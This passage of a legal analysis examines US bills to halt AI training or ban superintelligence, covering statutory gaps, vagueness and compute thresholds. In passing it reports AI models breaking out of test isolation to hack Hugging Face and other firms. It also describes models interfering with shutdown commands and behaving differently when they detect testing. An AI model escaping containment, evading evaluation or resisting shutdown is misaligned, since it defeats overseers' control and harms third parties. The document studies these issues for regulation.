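A training halt based on an incident would need a further finding, because an accident with a model already on sale does not show that training its successor is dangerous. Congress could require the Secretary to find a connection between the incident and the new training, for example that the developer is using the same training method that produced the behavior behind the incident.

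### Why the Hugging Face breach might not count

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Developers try to make models misbehave in these tests, so without the exclusion a successful test could lead to a shutdown order. But the exclusion may also cover the incident that Lieu and Moran cite as a reason for the bill.

In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had earlier said that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation," as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the breach was not a covered incident because it happened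 during structured testing.

The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment," and Hugging Face's systems were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing," which the bill does not define and which presumably need not be controlled in the same way. A stronger argument would be that attacking a stranger's computers is not part of any test, wherever the attack began. That argument fits the purpose of the exclusion, but OpenAI would still have a serious defense based on the wording.

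OpenAI could also argue that the bill does not cover the model involved in the breach, which OpenAI (2026) described as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The text is less clear, because that requirement appears in the definition of a covered company, while a covered system only has to pass the cost test. Since OpenAI sells other models, the government could argue that its expensive prototypes are covered too. The bill would not apply to a company that offered no systems to third parties, however large its training runs.

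By early August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu cited these hacks as a reason to pass the bill quickly, but the bill's testing exclusion might exempt them as well. Limiting the exclusion to events that affect nobody outside the test would solve the problem.

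### The order and the appeal

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their agreement. The bill requires no written finding at that stage. The Secretary must explain the determination in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. A training halt would need the same verification, which the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act lacks.

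The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond by then, the request is denied. The company could therefore wait up to a week after receiving the order for an answer. It also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The bill has no criminal penalties, and the Secretary must offer a hearing before imposing a fine.

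The bill does not say how long an order lasts or what the company must do to end it. Suppose a company shuts down a model in March and fixes the flaw in June. By then it has missed the deadlines for reconsideration and D.C. Circuit review, and the bill gives it no other way to apply for release from the order. It could ask the Secretary informally and, if refused, try to sue under general administrative law. Its best argument would be that a shutdown is no longer "proportionate" once the danger has passed. Lutnick's June order left Anthropic in a similar position.

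### Could the Secretary stop a training run?

The emergency clause lets the Secretary order proportionate action, "which may include any of the actions" that companies must be able to take. Those actions concern running a model and giving people access to it. A developer would therefore argue that the clause does not cover training, citing the interpretive canon *expressio unius*. Under this canon, when a law names some members of a group, a court may infer that Congress meant to leave out the rest. For example, a park sign that permits bicycles and scooters implies that motorcycles are not allowed.

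The words "may include" weaken that inference, because they usually introduce examples. In *Chevron U.S.A. v. Echazabal* (2002), a disability law said that an employer's standards "may include" a rule about danger to others. A worker with a liver condition argued that the law therefore did not let employers reject people who would endanger only themselves. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to treat that one example as the limit of the employer's power.

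The list itself could also give the government some support. Developers often finish a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they adjust it according to its scores. Producing those attempts is inference, so an order to stop all inference would stop this kind of training too. An order to "shut down" a system might also prevent further training of it. But neither order would keep the developer from training a new model, which would have caused no incident and might not yet have used $100 million of computing power.

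To stop the new model, the government would have to rely on the general phrase "action proportionate to" the incident, which would be a weak basis after the tariff ruling. Gorsuch would find no specific reference to training. The context that Barrett and Kagan would consult also favors the developer, because the duty to notify users implies a product in use and the section's title refers to "deployment-corrections."

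The bill lists "compute allocation" among the things a company might have to throttle. The government's best argument that the bill covers training rests on this phrase, because training uses computing power. But the phrase appears in the instructions for writing rules, not in the emergency clause, and it describes a step in correcting deployment.

Developers could also quote Lieu, who told CNBC, "We don't slow down how they build their models." MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that he repeated the point in October. Judges give little weight to a sponsor's television interviews, but Lieu's description matches the bill's text. A court would probably hold that the bill does not authorize a training halt, except where shutting down a particular model also stops its training.

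### What the omission could do to a president's order

If Congress passes the bill unchanged and a president later orders a company to stop training a model, relying on presidential power alone, the company would argue that Congress had considered AI emergencies and chosen to let the government stop only finished systems, and only after an incident. On that view, the order would fall in Youngstown category three.

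In the steel seizure case, the Court had much stronger evidence of what Congress wanted, including an amendment Congress rejected in 1947. The AI Kill Switch Act would contain no exclusivity clause, and its silence on training may show only that Congress was dealing with a different problem.

Government lawyers could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran even though no statute specifically authorized the suspension. The Court treated related statutes as a sign that Congress accepted broad presidential action in that field. But it also relied on a long history of presidents settling claims with foreign governments, and presidents have no comparable history of stopping AI training.

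The bill would probably harm a president's case only a little, because the case would already be weak. The harm would grow if the committee report repeated Lieu's assurance about how companies build their models. The bill could also hurt a president who relied on an older statute, because a company could argue that Congress would not have needed to authorize AI shutdowns if the government already had that power.

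Congress could prevent most of this with a savings clause stating that the Act does not limit any other authority to suspend AI training. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, it would have to reconcile the two laws, because that bill has an exclusivity clause. A savings clause would not create any new power, though. To create one, Congress would have to add "suspend training" to the actions the Secretary may order and extend the definitions to models still in training.

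### Support, objections and status

Lieu's office lists the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI among the bill's supporters. It also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favored requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is about the companies' duty to keep a switch, which is easier to support than the government's power to use it. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed the idea of a mandatory kill switch in October but opposed a moratorium on development.

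Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The date of Lieu's draft, July 13, is evidence against this, because OpenAI did not disclose its part in the breach until eight days later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were more likely to misuse the power than to stop a cyberattack with it. He also warned that companies would do only what the government's standard required instead of competing on safety, and that American developers could lose ground to Chinese ones.

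Thierer's worry about misuse is the most serious of these, because the bill sets a low threshold for loss of control and allows orders with no end date. He also raised First Amendment concerns. Reason magazine cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch," which its backers abandoned partly over fears for free speech.

Foreign governments are also concerned. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to counter talk of a U.S. "kill switch" over technology used abroad.

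The bill would also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lieu told CNBC that the current version does not cover them, and even if it did, a developer could not recall the downloaded copies.

In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Republicans there were promoting four other AI security bills, and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* mentions no power to shut down a private company's model in any of them. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3. If he doesn't get one, he can reintroduce the bill from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18. The post is their fourth-highest. Lau and colleagues report that Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation that plans to help write AI bills.

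## Bills that write the pause into the statute

Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, a Secretary would have to find a danger or an incident before issuing an order. Congress could instead forbid the training itself, as it did when it banned TikTok by name. The major questions doctrine limits the powers officials may claim, so it has little application when Congress imposes the ban. The government would still have to prove in court that a developer trained a covered model, but not that the model was dangerous.

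### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The act would temporarily pause the training of large models and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could overpower humanity.

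The House bill's pause, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued safety rules. Developers could keep selling models they had already released, unless the permanent ban covered them.

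The list of forbidden acts improves on the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer argue that "development" does not include training. But a ban on modifying models could also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a flaw in its safeguards, so a drafter who copies the list should add an exception for such repairs. The definition of a covered system must also include models still in training, which the FRONTIER Act's definition may not.

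After the pause, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one. The bill therefore only postpones delegation to the department. If Congress wants the department to be able to prevent a training run by rejecting a plan, the statute should expressly grant that power, because a duty to submit a plan does not clearly include a duty to wait for an answer.

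### When the pause would end

The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Large federal agencies always have vacancies, so a court might have to decide how many vacancies a "fully staffed" department can have. A president could also prolong the pause by not nominating anyone to lead the department, or the Senate could by not confirming a nominee. Vacancies left the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, without a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022.

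If Congress refused to fund the department, the pause would last longer. Opponents of a regulation often try to cut the budget of the agency that enforces it, but opponents of the pause would have a reason to fund the department, and supporters would have a reason not to. A president who disliked the pause could try to end it early by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules.

A developer could sue over a long delay, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel agency action that is "unreasonably delayed." A judge could order an existing department to finish its rules, but could not make the President nominate a secretary or Congress appropriate money. The pause could also return unexpectedly if a court struck down the rules, say, a year after they took effect. The statute should specify whether developers could go on training in that case.

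Sanders used a different condition in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he introduced in March 2026 to stop the construction of new AI data centers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passes AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium." This condition would avoid arguments about staffing and keep the executive branch from ending the moratorium alone. However, if the President vetoed the later law, slightly more than a third of either chamber could keep the moratorium in force indefinitely. A fixed end date would avoid both problems.

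### Prison and the vagueness doctrine

The penalties are much harsher than in the other bills. A person who recklessly violated certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as forcing the company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

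States issue most corporate charters in the United States, so the statute would need to specify how a federal court could close a company that Delaware had chartered. Prosecutors might also hesitate to seek a penalty that would put thousands of uninvolved employees out of work. A daily fine, as in the FRONTIER Act, would be easier to use.

Criminal penalties also make the definitions more important. Under the vagueness doctrine, which courts derive from the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily.

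In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the vagueness doctrine to a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on some repeat offenders. The law counted earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury." One of Samuel Johnson's convictions was for possessing a short-barreled shotgun. To decide whether that crime counted, judges had to imagine how people ordinarily commit it, estimate the risk in that case, and decide whether the risk was serious enough. The Court held that this test left too much uncertainty, even though some crimes would clearly have qualified.

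The definition of superintelligence has similar gaps. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the term covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains." A developer would need to know whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field, and what counts as a domain. A system might beat every accountant at tax law but fail at running a small shop, and the definition does not specify how to weigh those results.

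The government has a good reply, because the Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A prosecutor could present the actual model and its test results, so no judge would have to imagine a typical model. The recklessness requirement would also protect a developer that had no reason to suspect what its model could do.

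This reply is weaker for the other half of the definition, which covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity." Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets that standard. A jury would have to imagine an attack, the defenses against it and the result, and the defendant could call respected experts who disagreed about all three. A judge might well strike down this part of the definition, at least as a basis for prison sentences.

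The sponsors had already narrowed the definition once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with their first announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. A developer could have argued that this covered ordinary chatbots. Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" and "a broad range" to "most" excludes more of today's systems, but the new wording does not specify how to measure "exceeds" or "most."

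The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call lists these characteristics as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, says the ban also covers owning or funding such a system, so investors could be liable too.

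Existing models readily show some of these traits. An AI that can bluff at poker, for example, has the capacity to deceive humans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The press release gives this objection some support by saying that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research.

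If most large developers were already violating the ban, officials could choose which to prosecute, and the vagueness doctrine is meant partly to prevent that kind of choice. After the June order against Anthropic, a court could easily imagine how an administration might use that discretion. The sponsors may intend a milder approach for existing models, because the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If so, the statute should let a developer that reports such a capability fix it without risking prison.

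The pause on large training runs avoids these problems because a developer can count the operations in a run and know whether it has passed 10^25. The pause could also survive a ruling that struck down the ban on superintelligence, provided Congress had made the two parts severable, so that one stays in force without the other. Congress could make the ban itself easier to defend in court by limiting prison terms to developers that continued after an official had told them in writing that their system was covered, though the ban would then depend on an official's judgment again.

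### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced a much milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would also impose its main prohibition directly, but that prohibition covers release rather than training.

The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a program to test advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and architecture details, as Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains. Nobody could deploy an advanced system commercially without complying. The text reproduced by Congress.wiki sets a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day" for violations.

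A developer can meet the condition for release by taking part in the program, without passing a test. Even if the Energy Department found that a model readily helps users make a nerve agent, the prohibition would not stop a developer from releasing it after joining the program and supplying everything the department requested. The government would have to rely on some other law. Congress could prevent this by also requiring a satisfactory result, but it would then have to define one.

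The bill has even less effect on training. Deploying a system means giving someone access to it outside the developer's custody, so a company could train a model of any size and use it internally without deploying it. The OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing would probably not have counted as deployed, since OpenAI had not released it. The duty to supply information covers training, and a developer that refused a request could be fined even if it never released the model. The department could learn that a developer had trained a dangerous system, but it would have no power to stop the next training run.

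The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, but the definition takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, which requires a vote of both chambers and normally the President's signature. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. The bill avoids that problem because a joint resolution goes through the same steps as any other law. It also leaves little room for a nondelegation challenge to the definition, since Congress would adopt every change. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead have the new secretary adjust the threshold every year, so Congress would need to tell the secretary what the adjustment is for.

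### A direct ban or a delegated power

The authority for a direct ban is easier to defend, and the TikTok ruling supports deference to Congress's predictions of harm. A developer could still challenge the ban under the Constitution, but could not win by showing that a Secretary had misread a statute or written a poor finding.

Writing the pause into the statute makes it rigid. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But if a hospital group needed a model trained with more than 10^25 operations to study cancer, a threshold based only on computing power would stop that training run too. No official could let it continue unless Congress had written an exception. If researchers later learned to build dangerous models with a hundredth of the computing power, the ban would not cover them until someone changed the threshold.

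A Secretary with delegated power could exempt the cancer model or impose conditions on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order based on a mistake would also lapse within months, while correcting a mistake in a direct ban would take another act of Congress. But the developer could challenge each order, and the government would then have to defend both the evidence and the Secretary's reading of the law.

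A direct ban suits a general pause on all large training runs, because the government would otherwise have to make a separate case against each company. A delegated power works better when a danger appears in one model and nobody foresaw it when Congress wrote the law.

Congress could enact both a direct ban and the FRONTIER Act, but it would have to coordinate them. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause restricts actions by officials, including prosecutions for violating the ban. If the government prosecuted a developer because of catastrophic risk, the developer could argue that the clause blocks the prosecution. The ban should therefore expressly refer to section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as the clause requires.

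### Support and status

Some employees of AI companies support the Sanders and Casar bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

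The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, did not endorse this bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary." Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department, with the State Department's help, to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one.

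The week the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, as The Standard notes, but a statute would override that order.

The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which also received S. 2938. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants her party to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

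It is unclear which committee would lead that work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. However, Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. The testing program in S. 2938 might instead pass as part of a broader proposal from Senator Blackburn's office, which includes an Energy Department program with the same name.

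## Compute, cost and capability triggers

The drafter has to decide which models the statute covers, whether Congress bans training directly or lets a Secretary stop it. Most of the pending bills base coverage on the number of operations used in training. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the price of the computing power instead, and the superintelligence ban depends on what a system can do.

| Bill | What brings a model within it | Equivalent at August 2026 rental prices | Who may change the number |
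|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | About $235 million | Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only |
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | More than 10^26 operations | About $235 million | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy |
| Sanders and Casar bill, pause | At least 10^25 operations | About $23 million | Secretary of the new AI department, every year |
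| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing power, from a company with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology | About 4 × 10^25 operations | Secretary of Homeland Security, every year |
| Sanders and Casar bill, ban | Abilities that exceed human ones across most domains ("match or exceed" in the first summary from Sanders and Casar), or enough to disempower humanity | None | No number to change |

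### Converting dollars into operations

The AI Kill Switch Act values computing power at "the prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States," as the Secretary determines. Converting $100 million into operations therefore requires a chip's hourly rental price and its speed. Nvidia's H100, which many developers use for training, had a median on-demand price of $3.38 an hour on August 11, 2026, across the 285 listings that the price comparison site GetDeploying was tracking. In theory an H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Meta got about 380 to 430 trillion per chip when training Llama 3 405B, so 400 trillion is a fair working figure.

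- $100 million ÷ $3.38 = 29.6 million chip-hours
- 29.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.07 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 1.07 × 10^11 × 400 trillion = 4.3 × 10^25 operations

A developer with 16,000 of these chips would reach that total in about 77 days.

How much computation $100 million buys depends heavily on the rental price of chips. Small marketplaces rented H100s for as little as $1.49 an hour in August, while the largest cloud companies charged up to $12.29. At the low price, $100 million buys 9.7 × 10^25 operations, and at the high price only 1.2 × 10^25. The bill does not specify which chip, type of contract or date to use for the price. The date matters because the median price was about $3.00 a year earlier. A model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations would have cost $94 million at that price and $106 million at the 2026 price, so the price rise alone would have brought it within the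 bill.

Congress expressly gives the Secretary the job of determining the price, which should help the government in court. But if the Secretary could choose the price after learning how large a company's model was, the Secretary could also choose whether to cover that company. The statute should require the Secretary to publish one price each year and apply it to every training run that starts that year.

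Counting operations avoids the dispute over prices, but there can still be disputes over how to estimate the total. Engineers often multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.02 × 10^26 operations, barely over the FRONTIER Act's threshold. An estimate from the chips' running time and speed could easily come out a few percent lower, which would put the same model under the threshold. Since a willful violation of an order can bring ten years in prison, the statute should specify how to calculate the total.

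The method should also cover precision. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The FRONTIER Act counts both kinds equally, so a developer that switches to 8-bit could reach 10^26 operations for roughly half the money.

The Kill Switch Act's revenue test is a poor fit for a training halt. The U.S. House text requires a company to have earned $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill would not cover a model released in March until the following January, because it had no revenue the year before. The government would argue that the phrase also covers the company's earlier models. A software company that builds a model into its accounting package would also have to work out how much of each subscription came from the model. Revenue also doesn't determine how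 dangerous a training run is. The FRONTIER Act uses revenue only to decide which developers owe audits and other extra duties, and its emergency orders can reach a frontier developer of any size.

### How a fixed number ages

Researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ r^t operations after t years.

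The rate is uncertain, and the range of Epoch AI's 2025 estimates includes both threefold and sixfold savings a year. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field. After two years at the slower rate, the capability would need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the rental bill would fall from $235 million to $26 million, even if chips became no cheaper. At the faster rate, it would need about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, and the bill would fall to $6.5 million. The lower threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill would delay the problem only briefly, because a tenfold saving takes about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

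These figures assume that savings apply equally to every ability, which may not be true. A training method that makes a model better at writing software might do little to improve its ability in biology.

Newer models don't always take more compute to train than older ones. Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI seems to have gained more from reinforcement learning after pretraining than from a larger pretraining run. A compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model.

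Developers can make a small model more capable in ways that a count of its training operations does not include. In distillation, a model learns from a larger model's answers and may need only 10^25 operations of its own. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly add the larger model's operations to that count. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which uses extra computing power only after training.

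A cost test becomes outdated even faster if computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved, $100 million would buy 8.5 × 10^25 operations, so the Kill Switch Act would exempt larger models while better algorithms were making smaller ones more capable.

As computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, more companies will pass a threshold of 10^26 operations with models that are far behind the best ones. Drafters worried about small companies will want to let officials raise the threshold, while those worried about missing dangerous models will want to let officials lower it.

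### Who may change the number

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years. The Under Secretary may raise it, but not lower it, by regulation after public notice and comment. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill's criteria can favor lowering the threshold, which the Under Secretary has no power to do. The Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to include models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could now help build a biological weapon, the criteria would favor covering them, but Congress would have to pass another law to do so.

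An increase might also be hard to undo. Suppose one administration raises the threshold to 10^27 and the next wants to return to 10^26. A developer would argue that the bill authorizes only increases. The government would reply that an agency that can make a rule can normally repeal it, and that a repeal would restore the number Congress chose. The government has the better argument, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

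Raising the threshold could also end an emergency order early. Section 8 applies only to frontier models, so if a suspended model fell below the new threshold, its developer could argue that the Secretary no longer had power to renew the order. The criteria require the Under Secretary to consider how an increase would affect companies under sections 5 and 6, but do not mention section 8.

At the other extreme, the Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, a system's capabilities, how its developer makes the weights available, and any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant. The bill sets no upper or lower limit for its thresholds of $100 million and $500 million, so those figures might last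 only three months. A developer covered because of such an update would probably raise the nondelegation doctrine, and would have a stronger argument than under the FRONTIER Act, whose criteria at least make the threshold's purpose clear.

The choice also matters under *Loper Bright*, which lets Congress give an agency discretion but has judges decide what a statute means. Suppose a statute covers "advanced" AI models without defining the term, and the Commerce Department issues a rule that a model is advanced if its training used more than 5 × 10^25 operations. A judge would interpret "advanced" independently and could not get that number, or any other, from the word.

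Suppose the statute sets the threshold at 10^26 and lets the Secretary move it by regulation to anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 to cover models likely to have certain dangerous abilities. Congress would then have expressly let the Secretary choose the number, and a judge would check that it was within the range and that the Secretary had explained it reasonably. The range would also limit how far the Secretary's power could grow, which helps against nondelegation and major questions challenges.

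A cautious Congress could keep the final decision for itself, as S. 2938 does. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill from Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues that expired with the last Congress, did the same. It would have required the Commerce Secretary to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that models could pose. But at the rates above, a fixed threshold can become largely outdated in two years, and Congress often takes longer than that to pass a bill.

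### Faults in the FRONTIER Act's definitions

The FRONTIER Act is now H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The wording below comes from the sponsors' copy of July 22, and a drafter should compare it with the official print.

The FRONTIER Act's most important fault here is the phrase "was trained" in its definition of a frontier model, which may leave out a model still in its first training run. California's law, which the bill otherwise follows closely here, avoids much of this problem by covering a developer that "has used, or intends to use," enough computing power, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The bill keeps California's phrase about a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model but leaves out the words about intention. A developer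 could argue that Congress dropped them on purpose.

Restoring those words would help, but the government would then have to prove what the developer intended. The developer's budget, chip reservations and written training plan would usually be enough to prove it. Romney's bill instead relied on conduct, counting a company as a developer if it was "taking steps to initiate a training run."

A second phrase causes the same difficulty, and correcting the first would not fix it. Every frontier model must also be a "foundation model," which the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce." Nobody has made a half-trained model available, and it is doubtful that anyone is using it. The drafters presumably added the phrase to connect the bill to Congress's power over commerce. But in *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme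 Court read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce." Moving the phrase from the definition of the model to that of the developer would be safer, because the developer certainly does business across state lines. Romney's bill had a similar flaw, because it covered only models "accessible to users in the United States."

A foundation model must also be "designed for generality of output." A model built only to design proteins might therefore fall outside the bill, no matter how much computing power it used. Romney's bill covered both general models and specialized models in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cyber capabilities.

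The rule for adding up operations is also unclear. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification." But elsewhere the bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*, such as a new feature, which may involve no training. The definition also applies only to a model that is already a frontier model, so it is of little use in deciding whether a model has become one. The drafters probably meant a change to the model itself, and should say "further training."

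A compute threshold also leaves unclear whether a fine-tuned model's total includes the operations used to train the original model. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a startup downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 and fine-tunes it with a hundred-thousandth as much. If the original run counts, the startup has trained a frontier model for a few thousand dollars. The startup would argue that only its own 2 × 10^21 operations count. Congress may want to cover such a company, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, but the statute should then say that the original run counts.

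The other faults are clerical. The mistaken reference to "subsection (l)" is one of six such errors, and in each case the letter's position in the alphabet matches the number of the correct definition. This consistent pattern should persuade a court to correct all six.

The exponent needs checking as well. One electronic text of the sponsors' copy has "10✖26" where another has 10^26. The first may only be a file conversion error, but read literally it means ten times twenty-six, or 260 operations, which would make almost every general-purpose AI model a frontier model. A judge is unlikely to think Congress meant 260, especially since the sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office has 10²⁶. Romney's bill avoided the problem by writing out all 26 zeros.

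### Triggers based on capability

A model's danger depends on what it can do, so a capability trigger would not become outdated the way a compute or cost threshold would. If a new method let a developer train a model capable of designing a pandemic virus using a hundredth of the computing power needed today, the statute would still cover it. A large model with no dangerous abilities would be exempt.

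A single ability is easier to define than superintelligence. The superintelligence ban is open to a vagueness challenge because it relies on a comparison with human performance, and S. 2938's definition of superintelligence has the same weakness. According to Congress Docket, that definition combines long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance across domains with potential self-modification to circumvent human control. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office that gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of an ability the ban would cover. A laboratory can test for that ability by telling a model to shut down a thousand times and counting how often it interferes.

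Even a narrow definition depends on the quality of the test. Once most new models get nearly every question right, a test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. The questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. Some models can recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, so one that obeys every shutdown command in the laboratory may not obey them elsewhere. A model may also score poorly only because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

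For these reasons, Congress should not write a particular test or passing score into the statute. It could name the ability, such as giving a person without scientific training substantial help in making a nerve agent, and require the Secretary to publish and update methods for measuring it.

A statute that covered only models with a proven dangerous ability could not stop a training run until the ability had appeared. Before the run starts, there is no model to test. Developers can test copies saved during training, but a copy from halfway through may lack an ability that the finished model will have. Stopping the run after the ability appears may be too late if thieves can copy the weights or the model can break out of its test environment.

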